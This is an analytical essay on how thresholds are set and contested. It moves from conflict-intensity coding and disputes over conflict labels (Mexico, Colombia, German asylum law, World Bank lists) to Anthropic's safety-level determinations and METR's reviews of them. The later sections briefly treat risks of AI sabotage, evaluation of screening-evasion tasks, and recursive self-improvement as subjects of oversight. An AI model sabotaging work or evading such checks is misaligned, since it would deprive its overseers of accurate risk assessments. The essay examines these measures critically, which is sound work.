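If coders differ in a stable way, a statistical model can correct for part of the difference. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, does this for country experts' ratings of political institutions. Its model treats what the experts rate as a continuous quantity that nobody observes directly. In the model, each expert perceives that quantity with some error and then reports a level according to personal thresholds, or cut points.

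If conflict severity runs from 0 to 10, coder A might call anything above 5 a war, while coder B starts at 6. A conflict with a severity of 5.5 is then a war to A and a limited war to B, even if both perceive its severity perfectly. One such case is weak evidence that their thresholds differ, since either coder might have made a mistake. But if A repeatedly gives the higher level on cases they share, and B almost never does, the model will estimate a lower threshold for A. It can then count "war" from A as weaker evidence of severity than "war" from B. It also estimates how erratic each coder is and gives less weight to the erratic ones.

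The model requires coders to rate some of the same cases. If coder A covers only Africa and coder B covers only Asia, the model can't separate greater leniency in A from greater violence in Africa. V-Dem therefore has some experts rate more than one country. It also asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented cases, where differences in their answers can't come from different knowledge of a real country.

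Even with enough overlap, the model can estimate coders' thresholds only relative to one another. It could have shown that the Winnipeg neurologist needed less evidence than the New Orleans neurologist to call a case certain, but not which of them was right about the disease. Estimating the thresholds also requires each coder's separate answers, so nobody can recover them from published data that contain only one agreed value.

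## Governments and courts that contest a conflict's level

Coders usually settle disagreements about a conflict's level within their own project. Once the level is public, the governments and people it concerns can contest it too. They may dispute the facts, for instance by arguing that a death toll is too high. They may accept the facts but reject the rule that turns them into a level. Or they may deny that whoever assigned the level has any right to judge. A recount can settle a dispute about deaths, but not one about the rule or the right to judge.

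### Mexico's second place

In May 2017 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, released a survey that ranked Mexico's fight with drug cartels as the second deadliest armed conflict of 2016. VOA reported that the institute counted 23,000 deaths in Mexico, out of 157,000 in armed conflicts worldwide. Syria came first with 50,000. Afghanistan had 17,000 and Iraq 16,000, according to PVAngels' *Government Criticizes Report Which Says It's Second Most Deadly Country*.

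Mexico's interior and foreign ministries rejected the ranking the next day. Their joint statement (quoted in Flores da Cunha, 2017) called it irresponsible and incorrect to say that Mexico had a "non-international armed conflict", the legal term for a war between a state and armed groups or among such groups. They argued that neither the existence of criminal groups nor the use of soldiers to keep order is enough to make one. They also complained that the institute's figures came from unknown sources and its estimates from uncertain methods.

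The ministries were right that neither gangs nor army patrols are enough to establish an armed conflict in Mexico, but they did not show that there was none. Under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, the answer depends on how intense the fighting is and how well organised the armed groups are. On the usual reading, the groups do not need a political aim, so a cartel with a working command structure could qualify if the fighting were intense enough.

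Their complaint about the numbers was stronger. PVAngels describes the 23,000 deaths as intentional homicides, which in any country include killings in bar fights and within families. If just over 6,000 of the deaths, or about 26 percent, had nothing to do with cartels, Mexico would have ranked below Afghanistan. If another thousand were also unrelated, it would have ranked below Iraq too.

Estévez-Soto (2017), in *A report says that Mexico is the second-deadliest conflict zone*, also rejected the claim as untrue. The ranking also failed to account for population. Mexico had about 125 million people, so 23,000 deaths come to roughly 18 per 100,000. Afghanistan, with about 35 million, had nearly 50 per 100,000. This is an objection to the rule of ranking by total deaths, since even a perfect count of conflict deaths would have favoured large countries.

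In June the institute admitted "a methodological flaw in our calculation of estimated conflict fatalities" and said that the figures needed revision. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported the admission in *Study Calling Mexico World's Second Deadliest Country Wrong, Researchers Admit* (2017). Donald Trump had already used the findings to argue for a wall on the Mexican border. The institute also rejected his description of Mexico as the second deadliest country in the world. The survey had ranked armed conflicts, not how dangerous countries are.

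So the government won at least part of the factual argument. The institute made an admission about its count of deaths but did not concede that Mexico had no armed conflict.

No loan or legal duty depended on the ranking. *Why Mexico Is Fighting Its Designation As The Second Most Violent Country* (Diaz, 2017) quotes David Agren, a reporter based in Mexico, who attributed the government's objection partly to its being "very image-conscious". This is one journalist's reading, but it is consistent with how quickly the government replied.

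### Colombia's denial of an armed conflict

While Colombia's army was fighting a large guerrilla force, the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), Álvaro Uribe, president from 2002 to 2010, maintained that the country faced a terrorist threat and had no internal armed conflict. He saw the FARC as terrorists who lived on drug money and attacked a democracy, and he thought that speaking of a conflict gave them a dignity they had not earned.

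Uribe objected to the rule because he wanted the groups' methods and motives to count, though most conflict researchers leave these out. He did not dispute that soldiers and guerrillas were killing each other. The FARC had long before declared the kind of aim that UCDP requires, and UCDP listed the conflict as active throughout Uribe's presidency.

In 2007, while Uribe was still president, Colombia's Constitutional Court held in judgment C-291 that the existence of an armed conflict depends on objective facts, whatever the government calls the situation. The army was therefore bound by the laws of war even if the president refused to use the term.

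Uribe's successor, Juan Manuel Santos, signed the Victims and Land Restitution Law in June 2011. Article 3 defines victims as people who have suffered harm since 1 January 1985 through serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law "on the occasion of the internal armed conflict". The phrase made the existence of a conflict a condition for benefits. People who meet the definition can register for compensation and other help, and those who have lost land since 1991 can ask to have it returned. The register holds more than nine million names.

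Uribe objected that the wording could lead to the guerrillas being recognised as belligerents, a status closer to that of a state at war. But the same article of the law forbids reading the definition of a victim as political recognition of an armed group. Similarly, the article on internal conflicts shared by the Geneva Conventions ends by stating that its application does not affect the parties' legal status. Uribe's fear therefore had a weak legal basis, though a label can still change how the public sees a group.

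The law excludes victims of ordinary crime, so recognition also created a new boundary. A farmer qualifies if driven off the land by guerrillas but not by common criminals. Many cases fall between the two, because gangs made up partly of former paramilitaries kept displacing people after their old groups disbanded. In 2012 the Constitutional Court told officials to read "on the occasion of" broadly and to resolve doubtful cases in the victim's favour. In 2013 it ordered them to register people displaced by these gangs.

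The court gave officials a rule for boundary cases, which the conflict datasets mostly lack. The rule makes sense when a wrong refusal would leave a family without a home, which is worse than the state spending some money on a wrong acceptance. It would be a poor rule for a dataset, because resolving every doubt in favor of inclusion would inflate the count.

### Germany's minimum ratio of casualties

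German courts used a number to decide whether a war was violent enough for people who fled it to receive protection. Under EU law, someone who does not qualify as a refugee can still get "subsidiary protection" if they would face a real risk of serious harm at home. Serious harm includes a "serious and individual threat" to a civilian's life or person from indiscriminate violence in an armed conflict.

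The words "individual" and "indiscriminate" are hard to reconcile. The EU Court of Justice had addressed this in 2009, in *Elgafaji*. It held that violence can be so intense that any civilian would face a real risk merely by being in the area, and that an applicant from such a place need not show any special personal danger. But it did not say how intense the violence must be.

Germany's Federal Administrative Court filled the gap with a calculation in two steps:

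1. Divide the number of civilians killed or injured in the area by the area's population.
2. If the result is below a minimum, reject the claim that presence alone creates a serious threat. Only if it reaches the minimum, go on to weigh the other circumstances.

The court never set an exact minimum, but in 2011 it considered a yearly risk of about 1 in 800 far too low. In a province of 1.6 million people, that risk would mean 2,000 people killed or injured in a year.

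Two Afghan civilians from Nangarhar province, known as CF and DN, brought the case that tested this rule. The German asylum office rejected their claims, and the administrative courts in Karlsruhe and Freiburg upheld its decisions. On appeal, the Higher Administrative Court of Baden-Württemberg found that nothing about the men personally put them in special danger. But many fragmented groups were fighting in the province, some of them living among civilians, and nobody could control the area or protect its people. Looking at all the circumstances together, the judges thought the men qualified for protection, but they would not qualify if the number of casualties had to be considered first.

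The judges would therefore have reached opposite results under the two rules with the same evidence about the province. They asked the EU court which rule was right.

In *CF and DN v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law does not allow a fixed minimum ratio of civilian casualties to population as a condition for protection. The court accepted that the ratio is relevant, because if a high proportion of an area's civilians have been hurt, more are likely to be hurt in future, and this can help to establish a serious threat. But it ruled that a low ratio alone cannot end the inquiry.

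One of their two main reasons was that the law is meant to identify everyone who really needs protection. Objective and independent sources are hard to find near the fighting, so a single number may be unreliable, and a state that always relied on it would probably turn away people who qualify. If observers in the province of 1.6 million recorded 2,000 casualties but missed another 2,000, the true risk would be 1 in 400, but the official figure would be 1 in 800.

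The usual conflict datasets would make this error worse, because UCDP and ACLED record deaths, while the German ratio also includes the injured. A court that put their death counts into the formula would underestimate the risk even if the datasets included every death.

The other reason was that applicants would travel to countries with a lower threshold or none. This is an argument against different national thresholds, but a single EU-wide threshold would also remove the incentive. A broad assessment can also vary between countries, since judges may weigh the same facts differently.

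The court listed what authorities may consider:

- the intensity of the fighting and how long it has lasted
- how well organised the armed forces are
- how much of the territory the violence affects
- where the applicant would actually go
- whether the parties may be attacking civilians on purpose

The list resembles HIIK's use of several indicators, but HIIK also publishes tables for combining them, whereas the EU court gave no weights. The court's approach protects people whom a crude numerical threshold would exclude, but it leaves more room for two careful judges to disagree. That tradeoff seems fair where a wrong refusal could get someone killed, although applicants will find it harder to predict the result or to show that a judge made a mistake.

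The objection in this case was to the rule, so CF and DN did not need to prove that anyone had miscounted casualties in Nangarhar. The judges doubted that such counts were reliable and treated this as a reason for changing the rule. After the ruling, authorities can still count a low ratio against an applicant if they also examine everything else. Similarly, EU law lets an AI developer contest the class that its model's training computation implies.

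### Grades for areas instead of a ratio

The EU Agency for Asylum (EUAA) helps national authorities apply the same standards. Its *Interpretation of indiscriminate violence for the purposes of granting subsidiary protection* treats the casualty ratio as one example of the fixed quantitative criteria that the ruling forbids. The ruling would therefore also forbid a state from replacing the ratio with, say, a minimum number of attacks per month.

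The agency's country guidance sorts regions into ordered levels of violence. The lower the level, the more an applicant has to show about personal circumstances that increase the danger, such as a disability that makes it hard to flee or a job near likely targets.

| Indiscriminate violence in the area | What a civilian from the area has to show |
|---|---|
| So intense that presence alone creates a real risk | no special personal circumstances |
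| High, but less than that | some circumstances that increase the risk |
| Present, but not high | stronger circumstances |
| Too low for a real risk in general | this ground for protection is generally unavailable |

Analysts consider the number of violent incidents (often using ACLED's data), civilian casualties, the armed groups' methods, the spread of the fighting and how many people have fled, and no single figure determines the level they assign.

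The agency defines its thresholds in words, so two analysts could disagree about whether a province's violence was "high". Such a disagreement matters less than it would under the German rule. German courts rejected applicants from a province just below their line unless they had a special personal reason to fear harm, whereas on the agency's scale an applicant from a province one level lower has to show somewhat more. National authorities must take the guidance into account, but they still decide each claim themselves.

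ACLED's incident counts include events without deaths, so a province with frequent nonlethal clashes can look more dangerous than one with a few massacres. Reading the incident counts alongside casualty figures reduces the risk of that mistake.

### The World Bank's list of countries in conflict

The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, publishes a yearly list of places affected by conflict. From its 2020 fiscal year (FY20), which began in July 2019, it classified conflicts by their death tolls in both ACLED and UCDP. The World Bank's *Historical Overview* gives these cut points:

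| Class | Total deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people, ACLED | Deaths per 100,000 people, UCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High intensity | above 250 in ACLED and above 150 in UCDP | above 10 | above 10 |
| Medium intensity | the same | 2 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Medium intensity, rapid decline in security | no separate minimum | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |

For the last row, casualties also had to have more than doubled in a year.

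The Bank required both datasets to agree, which protected it against errors that put a country over the threshold in only one of them. But an undercount in either dataset could keep a country off the list. If each dataset correctly placed a violent country above the threshold 80 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, both would do so only 64 percent of the time.

The table also leaves some cases unclassified. If ACLED has 3 deaths per 100,000 people and UCDP has 16, the conflict is not of high intensity, because ACLED's figure is below 10. Read literally, the rule also excludes it from medium intensity, because UCDP's figure is above 10. The sensible reading is that such a country is at least medium intensity, but the printed rule does not provide for this. Mexico's totals for 2021, about 7 per 100,000 in ACLED and 15 in UCDP, would have gone unclassified for the same reason.

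### Ukraine's absence and Kosovo's exit

The figures of 3 and 16 come from an argument about Ukraine. In May 2022 Elliot Dolan-Evans, a lecturer at Monash University, objected in an E-International Relations opinion piece that the Bank had never classified Ukraine as in conflict, either during the war in Donbas or after Russia's full invasion. He accepted the Bank's thresholds for the sake of argument and maintained that Ukraine met them.

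His calculation doesn't work for Donbas because he used the war's total deaths, 1,530 in ACLED and 7,101 in UCDP, while the Bank used the previous year's deaths. If ACLED's total covered at least two years, the yearly average was under 2 per 100,000 people, below the ordinary cut point for medium intensity.

Dolan-Evans had a much better case for the invasion. ACLED had recorded 6,194 deaths by early May 2022, or 14 per 100,000 people, in little more than two months. He had no UCDP figure for 2022 and thought that UCDP had stopped recording, but more likely it had not yet released its data for the year. If a rule requires two datasets and a look back over a whole year, people applying it will be slow to recognise a new war, however obvious it is.

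He also criticized the rule. Until 2020 the Bank relied on its own score for the quality of a country's policies and institutions, the Country Policy and Institutional Assessment (CPIA), and on the presence of peacekeepers. Ukraine had no peacekeeping force, and the Bank doesn't disclose the score for countries that borrow on its ordinary terms, as Ukraine did. A war could therefore go on for years without meeting either criterion.

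The World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations* included Ukraine among 21 places under "Conflict". The death toll alone would explain the listing, so it does not show that the objection worked.

The value of a listing is in dispute. Dolan-Evans argued that it would give Ukraine more flexible loans with better repayment periods, and might strengthen its case for debt relief. In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the World Bank (2026) describes administrative uses for the old list, such as tracking its work in conflict zones, reporting results, and making internal decisions about budgets and staff. Those decisions can affect a country, but they don't entitle it to cheaper loans. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), another lender, adopted the Bank's thresholds in March 2022, according to the IMF's *List of Fragile and Conflict-Affected States (FCS)*.

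Governments may also want to leave the World Bank's list of fragile states. Kosovo's finance minister, Hekuran Murati, celebrated when the country came off the list in FY26. He expected the change to improve Kosovo's image and its standing with foreign investors, according to Periskopi's *World Bank turns Kosovo away from the list of French States* (a machine-translated report; "French" should read "Fragile").

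Kosovo had been on the list for fragility, so death counts played no part in its exit. In a paper on its work in Kosovo, the World Bank (2025) says a country is listed as fragile if it has a peacekeeping mission or a CPIA score below 3. Kosovo scored 3.6 in 2024, the highest of any listed country, so the UN mission there must have kept it on the list. That mission is still in place, with reduced duties, so the Bank seems to have changed how it applied the peacekeeping criterion.

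### The new rule of July 2026

The Bank replaced this system in July 2026. Under the World Bank's *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026), a country is on the public list if at least 20 percent of its people live in provinces or similar areas with "elevated" numbers of conflict deaths. The Bank's summary of the rule doesn't give a number for "elevated". The first list covers June 2025 to May 2026 and has 24 countries. The Bank now takes its data on deaths from ACLED alone, and it puts countries with weak institutions on a separate list.

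The new rule measures how widespread violence is, which the old national death rate could hide. It also makes a country's listing depend on its provincial borders. If a country has 10 million people and all the fighting is in one province of 2.2 million, the share is 22 percent and the country is on the list. If the government splits that province into two of 1.1 million each and all the fighting is in one of them, the share falls to 11 percent and the country drops off.

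Violence can also remove a country from the list by driving people away. If 300,000 people flee that province for safer ones, it has 1.9 million left, or 19 percent of the population. The country would drop off the list only if the Bank used up-to-date population figures, so an old census would give the more sensible result here.

The change to a single dataset gives ACLED's own coding decisions more influence. The Bank's strategy leaves organised criminal violence out of the public list, on the grounds that the Bank has no expertise in fighting crime. But ACLED's data include gang killings in some countries, such as Mexico. Anyone reproducing the list has to know how the Bank separates those deaths from the rest. Haiti is an obvious boundary case because gangs do much of the killing there, yet it was under "Conflict" on the last of the old lists.

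The Bank will also identify countries at risk of conflict within the next few years, but only in confidence, because it fears that a public list could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Investors might leave a listed country and make it less stable. Secrecy avoids that harm and spares the Bank some complaints, but it also means that outsiders can't check whether the Bank treated similar countries alike.

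### Whether higher stakes bring more objections

These episodes fit badly with the idea that governments protest most when a level costs them money or creates legal duties. Mexico's government objected within a day to a ranking that had no legal consequences. Colombia's government dropped its denial in the same law that made the label expensive. Kosovo's finance minister was pleased to leave a list even though, if Dolan-Evans is right, being on it can bring better loans.

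The stakes seem to affect who objects and in which direction. A government has reason to argue for a lower level when the label mainly brings embarrassment, while people who would gain protection or money from the label have reason to argue for a higher one, as CF and DN did. The same government can have both incentives. Dolan-Evans thought Ukraine might resist being classed with the poorest borrowers, despite the cheaper loans, because it wanted to keep investors' confidence. Two Ukrainian ministries did not answer his questions, so this is a guess.

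When legal duties depend on a conflict's level, people can also challenge that level in court. CF and DN could appeal through the German courts until a judge referred the question to the EU Court of Justice. Mexico could only issue a statement and hope that the institute would reconsider. If disputes are more visible where legal rights depend on a level, this may be partly because courts publish their judgments.

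A handful of episodes cannot show whether governments object because a rating has consequences, especially when those episodes are well known because somebody objected. HIIK rated 53 conflicts as limited wars or wars in 2025. A researcher would have to count the governments that said nothing about such ratings and compare them with governments facing similar ratings that triggered a payment or a duty. Both counts would miss private complaints, which officials with direct access to a lender may prefer to make.

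The IMF's decision of March 2022 attached new consequences to thresholds that were already in use, so it offers a possible test of whether stakes matter. If governments contest their classification more when the stakes are higher, they should have begun to query it more often after that date. But Russia had invaded Ukraine two weeks earlier, and many governments would have paid more attention to conflict lists that year anyway.

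Researchers could also look for signs of political pressure in the distribution of ratings. If officials shade their judgements to avoid a duty, unusually many cases will fall just below the threshold that triggers it. Researchers can use this method to detect influence that nobody admits to, but they can also mistake the effects of an ordinary coding procedure for political pressure. For example, UCDP's extra searches for conflicts a few deaths short of 25 would reduce the number of cases just below that threshold even without government pressure.

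## Anthropic's safety levels and the models it could not place

Mexico could protest against its ranking because somebody else made it. An AI developer with a frontier safety framework, by contrast, writes its own thresholds, tests its own model and records a decision, called a determination, on whether the model has crossed one. It also pays for any extra safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been fairly open about the cases it found hard to decide.

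### Safeguards tied to a threshold

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. As Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0, the policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a capability threshold, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, requires programs called classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, as well as stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such capable models would be like.

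Anthropic first used "ASL" for both models and safeguards. In October 2024 it limited the term to safeguards, so an ASL now indicates how the company protects a model, not how capable the model is.

The same revision required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, whereas under the first version the company ran tests specified in advance. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds for ASL-2 to be appropriate, or if they had passed a threshold and ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Read literally, the rule did not cover a model that was close to a threshold but still below it.

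### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having determined that it had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. The threshold covered models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use such weapons.

The system card for Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial assessed only written plans, so it could not establish that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model, but the gain was too large for it to do so for Opus 4.

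This was a precautionary classification, meaning that the developer treats a model as above a threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it. OpenAI has since applied similar "cannot rule out" reasoning to cyberattacks. Like the Colombian court's rule on doubtful victims, precautionary classification makes sense when one error is much worse than the other. Wrongly treating a model as above the threshold costs money and blocks some legitimate biologists, but missing a dangerous model could help someone start an epidemic.

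The drawback is that the doubt can last indefinitely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released 16 months after Opus 4, says that the company has "conservatively treated" earlier models as above the threshold, now called CB-1, and that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes it. Mythos 5.1 got these results on the automated tests:

| Test | Result | Mark that Anthropic considers notable |
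|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by gene synthesis companies | 1 pathogen of 10 | all 10 |

The model passed three marks and clearly missed the fourth, and Anthropic doubts that the DNA test predicts much about real viruses. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold. The document's opening summary, however, says that Anthropic judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, and does not mention the doubt. Anthropic also explains that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place, which is reasonable for managing the risk but leaves open whether the model has crossed it.

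### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic resolved its doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 the other way. On 10 February 2026 it announced that it had determined the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model that pursued goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic added that ruling out this level of ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

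By then the models did so well on most of the automated tests that the results could no longer rule much out. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, the determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. None of them thought that, with better tools and supporting software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

Unanimity among 16 people is weaker evidence than it sounds. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have a 19 percent chance of including none of them (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19). The respondents also worked for the company whose model they were judging.

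Staff also find it hard to judge how much a model helps them. In *wunan's shortform*, the forum user wunan quotes the system card for the previous model, Opus 4.5. The staff who used that model most reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, so a few very high answers must have pulled up the mean. wunan did not believe the numbers because an earlier study had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

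That study came from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report, published that February, which also cited a staff survey on automated research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, which readers saw only in summary.

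Besides using the survey, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. So Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 below the threshold but did much of the work that crossing it would have required. This made a wrong determination less serious, but it didn't make the determination more reliable.

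### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy, partly because thresholds set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Several models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the tests could not show whether they had crossed it.

Anthropic uses biology as its example of the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that someone could use the models to build a weapon, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is high either.

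Anthropic therefore supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which tests people on real laboratory work rather than on written answers. The results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

Because of this delay, a slow trial can show that the latest models are above a threshold, but it can hardly ever show that they are below it. Suppose a trial starts in January and reports in October, and Anthropic releases two stronger models in between. If the old model helped people a great deal, the new ones almost certainly do too, but if it helped very little, the new ones may still help a lot. UCDP does not have this problem when it revises an old death toll, because the year it is counting has ended.

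The ambiguity also weakened the policy's effect on others. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. It protected its own models when it could not rule out that they had crossed one, but it admits that this uncertainty made a weak case for asking the whole industry to do the same.

### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the company's old promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The promise did not depend on what other developers did.

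Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations if other companies do not. For future models, it requires a "strong argument" that the risk is contained instead of listing required safeguards. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

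Version 3.0 also dropped the entry-level researcher as a threshold, so Anthropic no longer had to decide the question it had put to 16 of its staff. Whether Anthropic must argue that a model will not commit sabotage now depends on how much people rely on the model, what it has access to and whether it could plausibly do serious damage. This is arguably stricter, because Anthropic has to make the argument even for a model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models meet the new conditions.

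The remaining research threshold is much higher and covers models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model that crosses it is "highly capable", which has two main consequences. Outside experts must review the Risk Report if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. And if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety.

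### One model under three wordings

Anthropic has defined this threshold in three ways since February 2026.

- **Version 3.0 (February):** a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.
- **Version 3.1 (April):** models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.
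- **Version 3.4 (July):** the same, except that progress must also be at least twice the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.

A footnote in version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains what doubling means. If computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective scale becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as large. At double speed, two normal years of progress happen in one year, so effective scale becomes 9 × 9 = 81 times as large. The footnote distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double progress.

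Suppose a model cannot replace the research staff but helps them a great deal. Suppose also that an index of AI capability rose by 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and that its fastest sustained rise before AI helped much was 12 points a year. The index is still rising by 12 points a year, but Anthropic estimates that without AI's help it would now rise by only 5, because the easy improvements have run out.

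| Version | Pace needed to cross | Result at 12 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 20 (twice the 2018–2024 pace) | below |
| 3.1 | 10 (twice the pace without AI) | above |
| 3.4 | 24 (twice the fastest earlier pace, which also exceeds 10) | below |

Even the first result is debatable. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take version 3.0 to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, and on that reading the model might be above the threshold.

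The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) discusses a case like this one. Anthropic does not want to count the threshold as crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI and progress keeps accelerating, so a steady 12 points a year would not cross it. The new comparison is also more practical because Anthropic can look up how fast its models improved in the past, but nobody can observe how fast they would have improved without AI.

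But the July wording can only make the threshold harder to cross. If progress rose to 22 points a year and would have been 10 without AI, the model would be above the threshold under versions 3.0 and 3.1 but below it under version 3.4. Version 3.4 also requires that a continued trend "seems likely" to bring further acceleration, while version 3.1 required only that it "could".

### A speed-up of about two

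Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

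METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", a wording that put progress below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

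METR also made its own estimate during eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR compared progress from March 2024 to October 2025 with progress since then, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

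| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

A threshold of 2 is well inside the main interval, so this is clearly a boundary case. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect messier real work.

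METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which supports Anthropic's determination more than the 1.9 figure alone does. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, progress without AI would be running at about 1.18 times the old pace, and AI would have multiplied it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. Under version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as both the old pace and the pace without AI. On these assumptions, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to pass both tests, which is near the top of METR's interval.

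However, the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If Anthropic expects the pace to keep rising, a current figure slightly below 2 is a weak reason to say the threshold has not been crossed.

Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

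Anthropic has put every later model below the threshold too. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that it had seen no sustained doubling attributable to AI. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2 in November, days after METR published its estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) rejected that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate.

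Whether a speed-up crosses a threshold can depend on its cause as well as its size. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that capabilities had improved faster than the previous trend, but that Anthropic attributed the gain to human research and judged that the threshold had not been crossed. Human advances will become harder to separate from automated ones as AI gets better at assisting researchers.

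### Replacing a specialist

Anthropic changed its higher biological threshold in May 2026, with version 3.3. The threshold, now called CB-2, concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

| | Help the model gives | Harm the weapon could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | far beyond COVID-19 |
| Since May 2026 | does the work of a scarce, world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

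The change raised the level of capability required and lowered the level of harm. A model that saved an expert team months of work on a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, but couldn't replace a top specialist, met the old threshold but doesn't meet the new one. The reverse is true of a model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic said the revision tracks the danger more closely. Asking whether a model can replace specialists makes sense if their scarcity is what now prevents such weapons.

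Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, though the evidence was mixed. In one exercise, five teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that the model can make up for much of the missing expertise, at least for designs on paper, though five teams is a very small sample.

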